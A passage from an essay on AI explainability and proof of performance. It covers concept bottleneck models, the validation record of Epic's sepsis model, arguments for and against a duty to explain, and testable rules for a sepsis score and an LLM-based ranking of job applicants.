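Developers can prevent leakage by training the two parts separately and passing on only a yes or no for each concept, but this can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Concept embedding models instead pass on a long list of numbers for each concept. They often match the accuracy of black boxes, but Parisini and colleagues argue that they do so at the expense of readability. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these models may also leak more. A buyer can test for leakage by correcting concepts in cases with known answers and checking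 whether the outputs improve as they should.

Even without leaks, the network that finds the concepts is unreadable. The pathologist can check its answer only by looking at the same image herself.

### Two rules that Rudin proposes

Rudin's stronger proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The ban depends on someone building the readable model and on a definition of "equally well". The reporting duty is easier to enforce and would give a hospital the figures to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of readability.

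### The case for proof of performance

London argued in 2019 that medicine often has to act without knowing why something works. Doctors have prescribed lithium and paracetamol without fully understanding their mechanisms, because evidence showed they helped. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed otherwise. London adds that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths.

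Ghassemi and colleagues made a related argument in 2021 for thorough validation instead of reliance on explanations for individual patients. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and a large group of colleagues including Ghassemi, calls for qualified experts to test an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and then certify the system.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness, because a model's inputs vary between hospitals while a lithium tablet stays the same. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left many images unusable. Proof of performance therefore has to come from the place where staff will use the model, and someone has to renew it when conditions change.

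### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. An outside validation on 38,455 hospital stays found an AUC of 0.63. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*). Hackstadt notes in *Beyond Explainability* that this performance was worse than the company had claimed. Later validations found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

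The model also seemed to perform better when it could use data recorded after clinicians already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

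London's side can cite this as a reason for hospitals to demand outside tests. But the first Epic model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum that people could have read if Epic had published it. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they suspect infection, so a clinician who saw the weights might have spotted the problem before any hospital switched the model on. She still could not have worked out from the weights how many cases the model would miss.

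The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, so it is less readable than the first. It also uses a different definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The alert thresholds in the table are set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

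| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the results matched or exceeded Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86 almost everywhere, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But a score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan and not at the other three sites. Staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organizations used the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

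Even a good AUC doesn't show that patients benefit. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which a warning flag combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* includes a randomised study of a septic shock alert that made almost no difference to early treatment, with rates of 39.0% when the alert was visible and 38.9% when it wasn't. The benefit depends on what staff do after an alert, so a requirement for proof should cover how staff respond as well as how the model performs.

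A model's average performance also can't establish whether its output is right for a particular patient. Wong and colleagues think the new model is probably better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital than sepsis that begins there. The 71-year-old man has been in hospital since his operation two days ago, so a hospital-wide figure may overstate how well the model works for him.

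### The case for keeping a duty to explain

Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that explanations help resolve disagreements between doctors and AI systems, whichever is wrong. They warned that without explanations, doctors might follow the machine to avoid blame. *“Just” accuracy?*, a 2022 paper, argues that allocating scarce medical resources fairly requires a fair procedure as well as accurate predictions, so the people who lose out need to know the reasons for the decision.

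Blackman and Veerapen examined 34 publications on both sides of the debate over explainability. They conclude that the arguments rule out black boxes that make clinical decisions alone, but don't establish a general need for explanations when a clinician decides. Their case is strongest on consent. Patients need to know the risks and benefits of a treatment, and doctors already treat many conditions whose cause nobody can explain. They cite an estimate that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom.

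On liability, they argue that courts ask whether a doctor decided reasonably given all the information she had. Doctors already rely on clinical guidelines, even though about half of their recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. A doctor can weigh a black box's output in the same way, as long as she knows how well it performs.

Their answer on contesting decisions is weaker. They say a patient can question the clinician who made the decision. But participants in the hiring experiment followed a strongly biased AI about nine times in ten, and a recruiter who does that has no reasons of his own to give an applicant.

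Blackman and Veerapen also think that testing and openness about development can deal with bias. The pneumonia model is a counterexample, because the problem was that hospitals might misuse a correct prediction. Explanations are useful for finding such problems, though mainly to developers and auditors.

A further objection is that human experts also give reasons that don't reflect how they made their decisions. In a 1970s experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they cited its quality and denied that its position had mattered. A recruiter may likewise reject an applicant because of her name and sincerely believe the reason was the gap in her CV.

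It would be inconsistent to accept a hiring manager's account as a record of how he decided while rejecting an LLM's. But organizations don't have to rely on his account. They can get a second opinion or compare his decisions across many applicants. An LLM needs more of this checking because the same hidden preference can affect every employer that uses it.

### Rules that a system can fail

A rule that asks for "clear and meaningful explanations" is hard to enforce, because an inspector has no way to show that a bar chart isn't meaningful enough. A testable rule would specify the decision the reviewer has to make, what she must receive, and how to measure whether it helps her.

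The rule should also forbid presenting stated reasons as a record of how the AI produced its output. A vendor could still show the recruiter a paragraph headed "Arguments for this rank", but could not write "The AI ranked her 34th because of a two-year gap" unless it had tested the effect of the gap. The sum behind a points score, a log of what the software did and the result of a rerun could count as records. An inspector can check compliance by reading the screens, the letters to applicants and the audit files.

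The table shows what such rules might require for the two invented cases. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would need to set its own.

| | Sepsis score | Applicant list |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's task | Decide whether to take blood cultures now | Choose 25 of 180 applicants to interview |
| What the reviewer receives | Local sepsis rate at this score, separately for surgical patients; inputs with their times; missing data; a way to correct an input and rerun | Each applicant's CV; the selection criteria; a link from every factual claim to the CV |
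| Test of the system | Calibration on recent local patients, using only data from before anyone suspected sepsis | At least 23 of the top 25 stay the same when the software runs again; swapping names changes interview rates by less than two percentage points |
| Test of the review | Doctors find at least 60% of planted input errors, and more than doctors who see only the score | A recruiter who can't see the ranks chooses more applicants from the top 25 than from the rest |

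The sepsis review test uses planted errors, such as mistyped temperatures, because the hospital knows the correct temperature but not whether a 40% risk estimate is correct. A hospital could plant 40 errors among 200 old cases. If doctors found 30, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 87%, so the rule also has to specify how many cases to use. The test should also count how often doctors reject correct inputs, since a doctor who rejected every input would catch all the planted errors.

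The sepsis rule could include Rudin's reporting duty. The vendor would state how many cases its model finds and how many a points score finds with the same number of alerts. If the model finds 60 of 100 cases and the score finds 59, a hospital may well prefer the score because doctors can check it by hand. If the score finds only 40, it would miss 20 more patients than the model, and few hospitals would accept that.

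Nobody knows the right list of applicants, so the recruiter tests the ranking for instability, bias and disagreement. To test for disagreement, a colleague could read 20 applications from the top 25 and 20 from the rest, in random order and without the ranks. If she wants to interview as many from the rest as from the top 25, the ranking isn't adding much by her standards. The employer should have someone other than the vendor run these tests.

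The employer could also make the list more readable. The LLM would only extract facts from each CV, such as years in payroll and certificates held, and a published points score would do the ranking. This is a text-based concept bottleneck, and it can leak in the same way if one of the "facts" is a score from 0 to 100 for overall fit. Years in payroll are much safer because the recruiter can count them in the CV. He could then tell the applicant in 34th place which points she missed, and she could point out any miscount by the software.
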